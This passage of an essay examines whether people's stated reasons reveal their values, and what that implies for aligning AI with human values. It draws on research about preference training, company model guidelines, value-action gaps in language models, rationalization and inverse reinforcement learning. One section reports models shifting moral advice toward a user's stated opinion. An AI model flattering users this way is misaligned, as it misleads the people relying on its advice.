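So defining values as whatever produces judgments is a choice about what to call "values", and no experiment can establish that it's right. It's also a choice about what AI should be aligned with. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish psychological targets, such as what people prefer or would prefer with full information, from normative ones, such as acting with compassion or following the true moral theory. They doubt that developers should simply aim at human preferences,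 since some humans are sadists. Someone who favors a normative target might not mind if an AI failed to copy whatever makes Ana condemn the woman with the flag.

### What training takes in

Basic preference training records only choices, so the AI learns from something like Ana's verdicts, whatever produced them, and the argument about stated reasons mostly doesn't apply. Annotators may pick whichever answer they would be most comfortable defending, which would be a good reason to distrust their choices. But that problem comes from social pressure, and it would exist even if people could explain themselves perfectly.

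Stated reasons can still enter the training data through the answers that annotators compare. When a user asks whether something is wrong, both answers will probably give reasons. If annotators favor the answer with the more respectable reasons, the reward model learns which reasons people find respectable, whether or not anyone bases their moral judgments on them.

Some developers also collect annotators' own reasons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of AI answers, mark which was better and by how much, and write a justification. They then trained several reward models from the same language model, including one that learned to write a justification before naming the better answer and one that learned only to name it. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two answers on RewardBench, a widely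 used test of reward models.

| Type of comparison | Trained on justifications | Trained on the bare choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad answers in conversation | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| Great and merely good answers in conversation | 82.2% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 84.9% | 90.9% |
| Average | 88.1% | 90.0% |

On average, then, people's reasons made the reward model slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from explanations written by people. We would expect this result if annotators often misreported their reasons.

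The breakdown makes that interpretation less convincing. Most of the gap comes from mathematics and code, but the researchers had collected justifications for general conversation. The justifications helped the model tell great answers from good ones, the task the researchers consider closest to their training data. Writing out a comparison is also harder than naming a winner, so the model might have done worse even if every justification had been accurate. The researchers warn that they had fewer than 7,000 training examples and gave annotators little structure for their explanations. They had also discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no overall preference, which may be the pairs where reasons are most informative.

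To find out whether the justifications were rationalizations, researchers would need to compare them with what influenced the choices. If annotators mostly praised accuracy but mostly chose the longer answer, a model trained on their explanations would learn a false account of their preferences. RewardBench scores can't show whether this happened.

### Principles that companies write

Companies' written principles contain far more explicit reasoning, so the argument should be strongest there. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's current constitution for its general-purpose Claude models. Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they try to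 explain the rules they include because they want Claude to understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it. When a developer trains a model on reasons as well as rules, it matters more that the reasons are good.

But these reasons differ from Ana's, because she is explaining a verdict on the flag that she had already reached, and she may be wrong about what caused it. When a company writes that its model should be honest, it describes what it wants from now on. The company could be insincere, or honesty could turn out to be a bad idea in some cases, but there is no earlier judgment for it to explain wrongly. The drafters also had outside reviewers and time to think, and they expect to revise the text, which they call "a perpetual work in progress".

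Drafters can still rationalize. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read stories influenced their verdicts, and that the philosophers then tended to endorse whichever principle suited those verdicts. People who write a constitution by starting from their reactions to example cases could easily do the same. A company also has interests to protect. Anthropic builds a technology that it considers potentially very dangerous, and Askell and colleagues describe this decision as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. That may be the company's reason, or it may be a justification for something the company would have done anyway. We can't tell from the text, because it would probably read the same in either case.

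In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

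Both companies ask their models to look beyond what people say. Newsroom America reports that the Model Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals, such as not switching to a different programming language. A model that followed this guidance wouldn't treat one sentence from Ana as a full account of her values. It would be less likely to adopt its users' rationalizations, but it could still adopt rationalizations in the guidance itself.

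A more practical worry is that the examples in such documents may not teach models what the drafters mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations all lead to the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do in difficult cases. The stolen medicine example has the same defect. Both of Ana's AIs get it right, so we can't tell from it whether they have learned her principle, her dispositions, or something else.

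The argument applies most widely to the justifications in the text used for the first stage of training, which developers control less than a document they write themselves. But that text also includes confessions, gossip, novels about self-deception and papers about confabulation, so a model that learns to predict it can learn that the reasons people give are sometimes false. The model has to learn something like this to predict whether a character in a novel who praises loyalty will act loyally.

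### Whether models choose by the values they state

The argument also assumes that an AI that has absorbed a principle will judge by it. Researchers have tested something close to this by comparing the values endorsed in language models' answers with the options the models choose.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

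Models agreed with most of the values, so some of their answers in the two tasks would have matched by chance. If models answered "agree" 70% to 80% of the time in each task, but their answers were otherwise unrelated, the answers would conflict in 32% to 42% of cases. The models' statements therefore predicted their choices better than chance, but far from perfectly. On the measure Shen and colleagues emphasize, which focuses on the values a model rejects, the best model averaged 0.56, where 1 would be perfect and random answers would score about 0.3.

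Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a model disagreed with "social power" at work in India but chose an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The researchers count this as endorsing dominance over others, but many people who dislike social power would still think a manager should keep a project on schedule.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) gave ten models and 47 people the same two tasks. One was a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In the other, they read problems posted on Reddit and chose among four actions, each expressing a different value. The correlation between how important a value was in the questionnaire and how often it guided choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. These figures are imprecise because each correlation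 covers only ten values, but there is no sign that models are much more or less consistent than people.

The models' average answers correlated strongly with the people's average answers, at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the Reddit problems. If the models had learned what people say they value and then applied it, their choices should have followed their questionnaire answers and departed from people's choices. Instead, they seem to have learned both what people typically say and what people typically choose, even though the two don't match. However, the ten models made almost identical choices, while the people differed enormously, so a model that matches the average person may be a poor match for Ana.

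The measured mismatch between models' stated values and their choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models always had to pick one of two values, the two rankings often matched badly. When they could answer "equal" or "it depends" while stating their values, the match improved for many of them, and for one version of Llama 3.1 the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Forcing a model to rank two values may produce something like a non-attitude, which then looks like a failure to act on a stated value when the model chooses differently.

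But when the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This drop reflects the method more than the models' values, because the models made few definite choices and the researchers left out the neutral answers, so there was little to compare.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices consistently moved further from it. But in Huang and colleagues' research, four models correctly picked the action that best expressed a given value 89% of the time, so models seem able to apply one value on request but not to follow a long list of priorities. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of instruction improved the match by about 23%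 with three values but only about 4% with six.

A model can also be wrong about its reason for a particular choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models choose between pairs of imaginary drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four features, such as a drug's safety and effectiveness. They used earlier choices to estimate how much each feature mattered, much as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes. The estimates correctly predicted 80% of new choices, but the feature a model named as most important matched the estimates only 61% of the time.

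This probably understates how well the models reported their reasons. The researchers identified the main feature based on the choice their estimates predicted, even when the model chose the other option. In those cases, a model that truthfully named a feature favoring its actual choice would have counted as wrong. Excluding these cases could raise the match to at most about 76%. The models also almost never named a plainly irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. Their explanations were imperfect evidence of what drove their choices, as people's often are.

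Some of models' preferences may not come from human statements. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do them. The models tended to avoid tedious tasks and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The researchers say that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences. They would also be hard to trace to a principle that someone professed.

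Anthropic worries about a related problem. It suggests that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. The official reason for the rule would be concern for users, but the model would have inferred a motive of self-protection from the behavior it was trained to show. If this can happen, a model may see through a rationalization instead of absorbing it, although the result could be worse than if it had believed the official reason.

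These results make it hard to argue that models simply generalize from people's stated values. But none of these researchers trained a model on a principle and checked whether it judged new cases by that principle. A developer could run this test with the two versions of Ana's AI, using many more verdicts and acts on which her principle and verdicts conflict.

### Reasons that suit the user

A model could also learn the habit of rationalizing without learning any particular rationalization. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested this in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 moral dilemmas. The simulated user asked what to do and raised considerations for and against an action. In some versions, the user also said early on whether they thought they should do it ("I think I should" or "I think I should not").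 Another AI model rated the final advice on a scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

Three of the four models, two versions of Gemini and one of GPT-5.4, moved towards the user's opinion by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Individual shifts were as large as 1.5 points. The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no significant shift. The AI rater also found that the models used more language vindicating the user's view after the user had stated it, especially in the next reply. The models that shifted most used more of this language. In one example, the rater flagged reasoning that seemed designed to let the user go ahead with a clear conscience.

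The average shifts are small, and a user's opinion can be relevant to advice about their own life. But the order of the considerations surely isn't relevant, and reversing it changed whether the models recommended the action in 13% to 22% of cases. So the models can't have been advising purely on the merits of the reasons they cited.

This is closer to Haidt's lawyer than anything in the research on models' stated values is, because the model finds reasons for a conclusion that somebody else has supplied. Preference training could encourage this if annotators favor answers that take their side, but Tennant and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. If that is the cause, the problem comes from people's choices between answers and can arise even if annotators never state a false reason. Claude's result suggests that learning from human text doesn't make the problem unavoidable.

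### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hargadon draws. People's stated reasons and principles are imperfect evidence of their values, so an AI that relied on them alone would sometimes get those values wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends a similar conclusion about preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of what someone prefers leaves out much of what they care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI developers to pay more attention to the concepts and reasons people use when deciding, which would be nearly the opposite of good advice if reasons were only stories. They also argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate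 those standards.

Hargadon's own conclusion, that training gives an AI the story instead of the values, requires much more. People's principles would have to disagree with their verdicts in important cases, the AI would have to follow the principles when it had evidence of both, and the verdicts would have to be the better guide to what people value. All three are true of Ana if her values are her dispositions and the AI learned only her principle, but the evidence doesn't show that they are generally true of the AI systems that companies train.

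The argument above can't establish the still stronger conclusion that there is nothing behind people's statements for an AI to be aligned with. In that argument, values are whatever produces people's judgments, and something must produce them. If disgust caused Ana's verdict, her disposition to feel disgust is behind her statement. Some writers on AI safety do doubt that "human values" refers to anything stable enough for a machine to learn. But *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay on how brains might implement values, says that human values exist and "guide the actions of real humans in the real world".

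Defending the strong conclusion would require showing that people's judgments follow no stable pattern. Choice blindness doesn't show this, because people usually give the same answer again when nobody interferes. Even in Huang and colleagues' survey, where each question had four possible answers, people chose the same action 69% of the time when a problem came up twice, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People may well have no real opinion about two polite replies to "Hello", but that doesn't show they have none about stealing a neighbor's medicine.

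Another argument that AI has nothing suitable to be aligned with accepts that people have values but denies that those values are justified. Dale and Saad compare this to discovering that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you would no longer have grounds for holding it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the part of the pill, on the grounds that it shaped our values without tracking moral truth. In the most ambitious version, all our values are mistaken beyond repair, so nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Dale and Saad do not endorse this version, and they consider arguments against all our values at once arguably the least plausible kind.

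A more limited version could apply to Ana. If she learned that her verdict on the flag came from disgust that has nothing to do with right and wrong, she would lose a reason to trust the verdict. That would be a reason to worry about the AI trained on her verdicts, but not about the one trained on her principle.

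## Whether reasons found afterwards can still be a person's values

Suppose Ana condemned the woman with the flag, and only thought of the principle that people should honor their country when someone asked her why. On Hargadon's argument, the principle isn't one of her values, because it is a post-hoc reason. Several psychologists and philosophers accept that people often arrive at their principles this way, but think these principles can still be useful, or can become the person's own.

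### Learning from one's own behavior

In *Rationalization is rational*, Fiery Cushman asks why people who make up reasons for an act so often come to believe them. Instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do, and they usually lead people to act sensibly because natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped them. But recoiling from a snake by instinct doesn't give someone a belief about snakes that she could use in planning. Cushman proposes that people gain such beliefs by rationalizing. They work out which beliefs and desires would have made the act a rational choice, and then adopt them.

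One of his examples is a custom in Fiji that forbids women to eat certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially dangerous to fetuses and infants. People there don't know this in any detail, and most mothers avoid the food just because it is the custom.

Imagine one mother who turns down a forbidden fish because everyone she knows would do the same. Later she wonders why she refused. According to Cushman, her search for an answer roughly follows a rule of probability:

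P(beliefs, desires | act) ∝ P(act | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The left side is the probability that she had certain beliefs and desires, given what she did. It is proportional (∝) to how likely those beliefs and desires would have been to make her refuse, multiplied by how plausible they were to begin with. "This fish tastes horrible" would explain the refusal, but it isn't plausible if she enjoyed the fish before she was pregnant. "This fish is bad for babies" is plausible and explains the refusal well, so she adopts it. She can now reach conclusions that the custom doesn't cover, such as that she shouldn't feed the fish to her baby or a sick relative.

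Her explanation is false, because she refused the fish out of conformity. But her new belief about the fish is probably true, which is why Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction. Rationalization can also mislead her, because the custom covers some harmless related species and she would conclude that those are dangerous too.

Something similar might be true of Ana. If respect for the flag helps people in her country to cooperate, her principle could capture part of what makes the custom worthwhile, and she could apply it to other matters, such as paying taxes. But Cushman is talking about what helps people survive and reproduce. He leaves it to philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want, and he concedes that "what is fit for nature may be unfit for ethics".

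Many of the critics who replied to Cushman's article doubted that people rationalize in order to learn. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks people mostly do it to protect their self-image. In one experiment he cites, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. Eating beef is no evidence about what cows feel, so the jerky eaters hadn't learned anything from their behavior. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka add that rationalization sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs less accurate.

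Weinberg and Weinberg point out that customs and habits may be out of date. A worker might see that older colleagues save little for retirement and conclude that she needn't save much either, without realizing that they have more generous pensions. She won't be able to learn from the mistake and try again.

Other critics noted that the effects in experiments are small. When researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one vacation destination over another, the participants' preferences shifted by 0.06 points on a six-point scale.

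Cushman replies that some rationalization is self-serving, and he agrees that this kind is common and often harmful. But he argues that another kind improves people's reasoning, and he thinks standard experiments are bad at detecting it. Experimenters usually trick people into an arbitrary choice, from which a sensible person should learn very little. A customer in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece without knowing why can learn more by looking for the reason. Cushman also cites research by Wim De Neys on a well-known arithmetic puzzle. People who answer correctly often need a moment's thought before they can say why, and the reasons they then find are sound.

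This is a fair explanation of the small effects, but it leaves Cushman with little direct evidence for the useful kind of rationalization, and he calls for experiments on how often it happens. The puzzle is also an easy case because anyone can check the arithmetic, while Ana can't check in the same way whether people should honor their country.

### Reasons for other people

Other people might do some of the checking. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that reasoning evolved mainly for argument. Speakers need to convince listeners who don't automatically trust them, and listeners need to avoid being misled. If this is right, people should look for reasons that support what they already think, and be more critical of reasons that others give them. Someone who argues for only one side, like the lawyer in Haidt's comparison, does little harm if another person argues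 for the other side.

Their most striking evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could break it.

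About 10% of people solve this kind of problem alone, but about 80% did in experiments where they worked in groups. Transcripts show that most changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them they were wrong, so they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, likewise found that the surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

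A choice blindness experiment suggests why discussion helps. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people give arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluate other people's arguments, one of which was secretly their own. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid. But Discover's article of the same title points out that about half of the participants did notice, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, so the result may partly describe people who weren't paying much attention.

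This is harder to apply to moral principles, because discussion helps most clearly on problems whose answer people can prove to each other. Mercier and Sperber describe the results for group tasks in general as very mixed. When people who already agree have to discuss something, they each add supporting reasons, nobody challenges those reasons, and everyone becomes more confident. When people disagree, discussion often brings their views closer together. In a later review, Mercier concludes that reasoning produces better outcomes when opinions conflict more. People who think flags are just cloth would therefore test Ana's principle better than neighbors who feel as she does.

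Reasons that people find for an audience may also reflect the audience more than the people themselves. Altay and Mercier, in their reply to Cushman, describe an experiment in which some people had to justify their choices. This made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. Each group moved towards the choice that its society would find easier to accept. Similarly, "it dishonors the country" may be better evidence of which reasons Ana's community respects than of what she would care about if nobody asked.

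Altay and Mercier also explain why people stick to such reasons. When Ana gives hers, she lets others know that she shares their values and will act on them, and they will think less of her if she doesn't. So a reason she found for other people's benefit can start to govern what she does.

### Making a statement true

Some philosophers think that when people say what they believe or value, they are partly making this kind of commitment. If someone asks Ana whether she believes that people should honor their country, she will normally think about countries and what people owe them, rather than search for evidence about herself as a biographer would. Richard Moran therefore argued that an answer like hers has special standing because she commits herself to the view in giving it, not because she has observed herself accurately.

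*Mind-making practices* (McGeer, 2015) develops the idea by comparing ordinary talk about minds with chess. A beginner learns to fit her moves to the rules and strategies of the game, with a lot of correction from other players. Once she can do this, she also understands what her opponents are doing, because they have shaped their play in the same way. If an opponent moves a bishop like a knight, she thinks one of them has made a mistake, and they sort out who it was. She doesn't look for private rules that would explain the move.

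McGeer thinks people similarly learn to shape their thoughts and actions to fit what they say about themselves. After Ana says she values honoring her country, her friends expect her to act on it, and they may object if she cheats on her taxes. She can respond by changing her behavior. The statement becomes true as she lives up to it, even if it described nothing about her at first. McGeer (2007) argued earlier that we owe people some deference about their own minds if we treat them as rational, responsible agents.

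This defense works better for stated values than for stated reasons, because Ana can live up to a value from now on but can't change what caused her verdict on the flag.

De Bruin and Strijbos (2019), in *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, apply McGeer's idea to confabulation. They think the most important thing is whether people can bring their words and actions into line, by changing either one. For example, shoppers who chose between identical stockings praised the quality of the pair on the right. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that if the researchers had explained the effect of position and repeated the experiment, the shoppers would have attributed their next choice to position. That would be a success, because the shoppers would have corrected what they said about themselves. Nobody ran this second experiment, so their prediction remains a guess.

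De Bruin and Strijbos contrast the shoppers with people who confabulate because of brain damage. These patients often seem indifferent to their mistakes and don't try to compensate, for example by using memory aids or asking others to correct them. De Bruin and Strijbos think we should stop treating people as authorities on themselves when their words and actions systematically fail to match. This is a matter of degree, and someone can be reliable in general but not when drunk or trying to impress.

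*First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, an essay on the same subject, gives people's statements more credit. It distinguishes attitudes that are commitments from mere dispositions to behave in certain ways, and treats self-deception as a conflict between the two. On this view, a self-deceived man could be right that he is committed to equality even though he regularly treats his daughters worse than his sons. We can still hold him responsible for failing to live up to that commitment, which would make little sense if it weren't his. But if no amount of contrary behavior counts against a commitment, it is hard to distinguish a commitment from empty words.

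Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, asks what people gain and lose by confabulating. People who confabulate may be right about their attitude and wrong only in explaining it. A shopper can prefer the pair she picked even though its quality didn't cause the preference. The main drawback is that a badly grounded explanation often leads to more badly grounded beliefs. The shopper may decide that this brand is better made and, as the philosopher Neil Levy suggests in another reply to Cushman, pay more for it in future.

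Bortolotti argues that people benefit from explaining their choices because it helps them see themselves as competent and largely coherent. If they didn't give an inaccurate explanation, they would usually give none, since they lack the information for an accurate one. Even an accurate explanation, such as "I chose it because it was on the right", would do less to help them see themselves as people who act for reasons. Seeing themselves this way also matters on McGeer's view, because people who don't think their choices express anything have little reason to hold themselves to what they say. But de Bruin and Strijbos object that sincerely endorsing an explanation isn't enough if the person's behavior keeps contradicting it.

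### Whoever controls the question

All these replies allow people to acquire values by explaining themselves, which gives a great deal of power to anyone who decides what they have to explain. Suppose Erik opposes government monitoring of e-mail, but an experimenter secretly reverses his answer on a form, and Erik defends the reversed answer by explaining why monitoring is necessary. A week later he still leans towards monitoring, as people in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments still leaned towards the altered answers on other political questions. He then tells his friends that he supports monitoring and votes for a party that promises more of it. If a statement becomes true as the speaker lives up to it, the experimenter has given Erik a new value by changing his answer.

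Levy raises this problem against Cushman, writing that we are "quite easily manipulated into attributing beliefs to ourselves" against our own interests. Besides choice blindness, he mentions cult members who become more committed when a prophecy fails, apparently because they need to explain why they gave up so much for it. A political campaign could exploit the same tendency, and so could a chatbot that slightly misstated a user's opinions and then asked the user to say more.

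We can't solve the problem by counting only values that people form without outside influence, because there may not be any. Ana learned to respect the flag from her parents and teachers, and on McGeer's account people need others to correct them throughout their lives. We therefore need to ask whether Ana's upbringing differs from the trick on Erik, and if so, how.

Stability is the easiest difference to measure, and requiring it would exclude a liking for a switched face that is gone a week later. But it would not exclude Erik's new opinion, which has lasted, or a cult member's devotion, which can last for decades. Requiring stability would also exclude some values that clearly belong to the person. Someone who gave up meat this morning after reading a good argument against factory farming has held her new view for only a few hours, but nobody tricked her into it.

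A more promising test is to tell people what caused their view and see whether they keep it. If Erik learns about the switch and takes back his opinion, it was never really his. If he says that he hadn't taken terrorism seriously enough before and now does, the trick seems more like a lucky accident that made him think. We don't know how many people would react in each way, because Strandberg and colleagues took their last measurement of attitudes before revealing the switches. Likewise, if Ana learns that she thought of her principle only to explain a feeling of disgust, she might drop it or decide that it is a good principle anyway.

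This test separates how someone came to hold a value from why they keep it, and only the reasons for keeping it need to be good. People can choose a career by chance, and it can still be right for them. However, thorough manipulation could also make someone accept how they came to hold a value. A cult member who learns exactly how the recruiters manipulated her may say that she is grateful to them. Erik has a milder version of this problem. He has rehearsed only the arguments for monitoring, so they will come to mind more easily than the arguments against it when he reconsiders.

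The research on argument suggests two ways to make the test stricter. Erik could hear the best case against monitoring from someone who believes it. He could also read his own defense of monitoring mixed in with other people's, since Trouche's participants judged their own arguments more accurately when they didn't recognize them. If he still favored monitoring after that, it would be hard to attribute his continued support to the experimenter.

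Another test is whether a value fits a person's conduct. Erik's conduct can show that he means what he says, which a questionnaire can't, but it won't show that the value is his own, because the manipulation may have shaped his conduct too. He might vote for monitoring only because he told his friends he would and doesn't want to look inconsistent. The cult member who has given away her house passes the test perfectly. The test is also unfair to people who fall short of principles they really hold, like a father who values patience but sometimes shouts at his children. And since de Bruin and Strijbos let people close the gap between their words and their conduct by changing their words, someone could pass by dropping every principle as soon as it became inconvenient.

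These tests apply only to the person who holds the value, but McGeer's example of the chess players suggests that the influence matters too. When one player corrects another, both know it is happening, and the corrected player can argue back. Ana's teacher may have been wrong about the flag, but Ana knew what the teacher was telling her and could later ask whether it was true. Erik couldn't object to the switch, because it worked only while he didn't know about it. We can therefore call an influence manipulative if it depends on the person not noticing it, or if it stops the person from questioning it afterwards. The second condition covers a cult that is open about its teachings but cuts its members off from everyone who disagrees.

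This standard doesn't draw a sharp line. Young children can't argue with most of what their parents teach them, so the most their upbringing can do is leave them able to question it later. Advertising often works best on people who don't notice it, and most of us wouldn't disown every preference it gave us. A manipulative influence can also leave someone with a value that becomes their own, as would happen if Erik kept his opinion after learning about the switch and hearing the case against monitoring.

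Ana can reasonably call the principle her own if she knows it began as an excuse for a feeling, has listened to people who reject it, and still tries to live by it. If she has only ever repeated it to people who agree with her, it may just be the answer her community taught her to give.

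## Ways of learning values without taking statements at face value

A developer can't tell from one statement whether the speaker lives by a principle or has only learned to repeat it. Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI to learn values without taking such statements at face value. Each method needs assumptions about how people's words or actions relate to their values, and post-hoc reasons could distort its results.

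| Approach | What the AI learns from | What developers have to assume | How post-hoc reasons could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching behavior | What people do | How people's mistakes affect what they do | People may act on a reason they made up earlier |
| Modeling how people answer | Statements, choices and repeated answers | How often and in what ways people misreport | Someone may give the same wrong account every time |
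| Asking better questions | Interviews and reflection | That the questions bring out values instead of creating them | The interviewer may supply the reason |
| Agreeing on standards for a role | Negotiation among the people affected | That the negotiators can tell good reasons from bad | People may present self-interest as principle |
| Extrapolating | Predictions of what people would want if they knew more | Where to start, and which changes count as improvements | Reflection may improve an excuse instead of exposing it |

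### Learning from what people do

Actions can seem more trustworthy than words because it is easy to claim a principle. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers people's goals from their behavior. These methods usually assume that people choose whatever serves their goals best, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to work out both what they value and how they go wrong.

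Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't determine what a person values. Suppose Ana finds her own old flag while cleaning, puts it back in the closet and goes out to buy rags. The table shows two explanations that fit her behavior equally well.

| What Ana values | How she turns her values into choices | What she does |
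|---|---|---|
| Respect for the flag | She picks the option that serves her values best | Keeps the flag and buys rags |
| Saving money (the flag means nothing to her) | Disgust stops her from picking the option that serves her values best | Keeps the flag and buys rags |

If the first explanation is right, an AI assistant should help Ana look after the flag. If the second is right, it should help her get over her disgust. Watching her with other flags won't show which is right if she feels disgust in exactly the situations where respect would have stopped her.

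Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's values as a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases, turns those scores into behavior π:

p(R) = π

Any values at all can fit the behavior, because some planner ignores R and produces π regardless. Even the opposite values fit. Let −p be a planner that reverses every score before applying p. Then:

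(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

On this account, Ana wants to dishonor the flag and always does the worst thing by her own standards. More observations wouldn't rule this out, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner adds very little to the program, so the absurd account of Ana is about as simple as the sensible one.

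Another absurd account, in which Ana values whatever she does and never makes a mistake, is probably simpler than the truth. A realistic account has to describe her biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account is therefore complicated, but they don't prove this part.

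People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI would need such assumptions too. Ana could tell the AI which explanation is right, but speaking is also behavior, so the AI would need a further assumption about how her statements relate to her values.

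Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. An AI that assumed this would think it very unlikely that Ana always does the worst thing by her own standards. It would also give more weight to decisions she had thought about longer. But it might not be able to choose between respect and disgust, since disgust could be a quick rule that usually serves her well. And if Ana spends the extra time justifying her first reaction, her decision won't be a better guide to her values.

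Experiments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to identify people's preferences from how their behavior changes across environments. For example, a friend could offer to cut up Ana's flag where she wouldn't have to see or touch it. If she still refused, respect would be the more plausible explanation, assuming her disgust depends on seeing or touching it.

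Behavior can also help predict what people will do, even if it doesn't reveal why. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then choose between 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices when given a person's earlier choices, and 71% when given the instructions instead. It predicted as well from just two earlier choices as from the instructions.

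The difficulty was mostly in writing the instructions, since AI-generated instructions for the same task worked about as well as the choices. When people had to pick a method, they picked the one that was more accurate for them no more often than they would have by chance.

However, Ellis and Huang's measure rewards an AI for predicting people's mistakes. Some participants often showed a well-known inconsistency, such as preferring a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but preferring the larger prize when the chances of winning both shrank in the same proportion. Their choices were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. If the inconsistency is a mistake, their instructions may describe what they want better than their choices do, but if it isn't, the instructions leave out something they care about. We can't tell which from the predictions, and choices between lotteries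 reveal little about moral values anyway.

### Treating a statement as evidence

A doctor doesn't ignore a patient's account of when the pain began, even though patients often misremember. An AI could similarly treat what people say as evidence from a fallible source and combine it with what they do:

P(values | statement, choice) ∝ P(statement | values) × P(choice | values) × P(values)

Suppose the AI initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana cares about the flag itself, and she says she does. If 90% of people who care would say so, but 60% of people who don't care would also say so because it is the respectable answer, the probability rises only to 60%. The AI then learns that she kept her old flag when nobody was watching. If 80% of people who care would do this, compared with 30% of people who don't, the probability rises to 80%.

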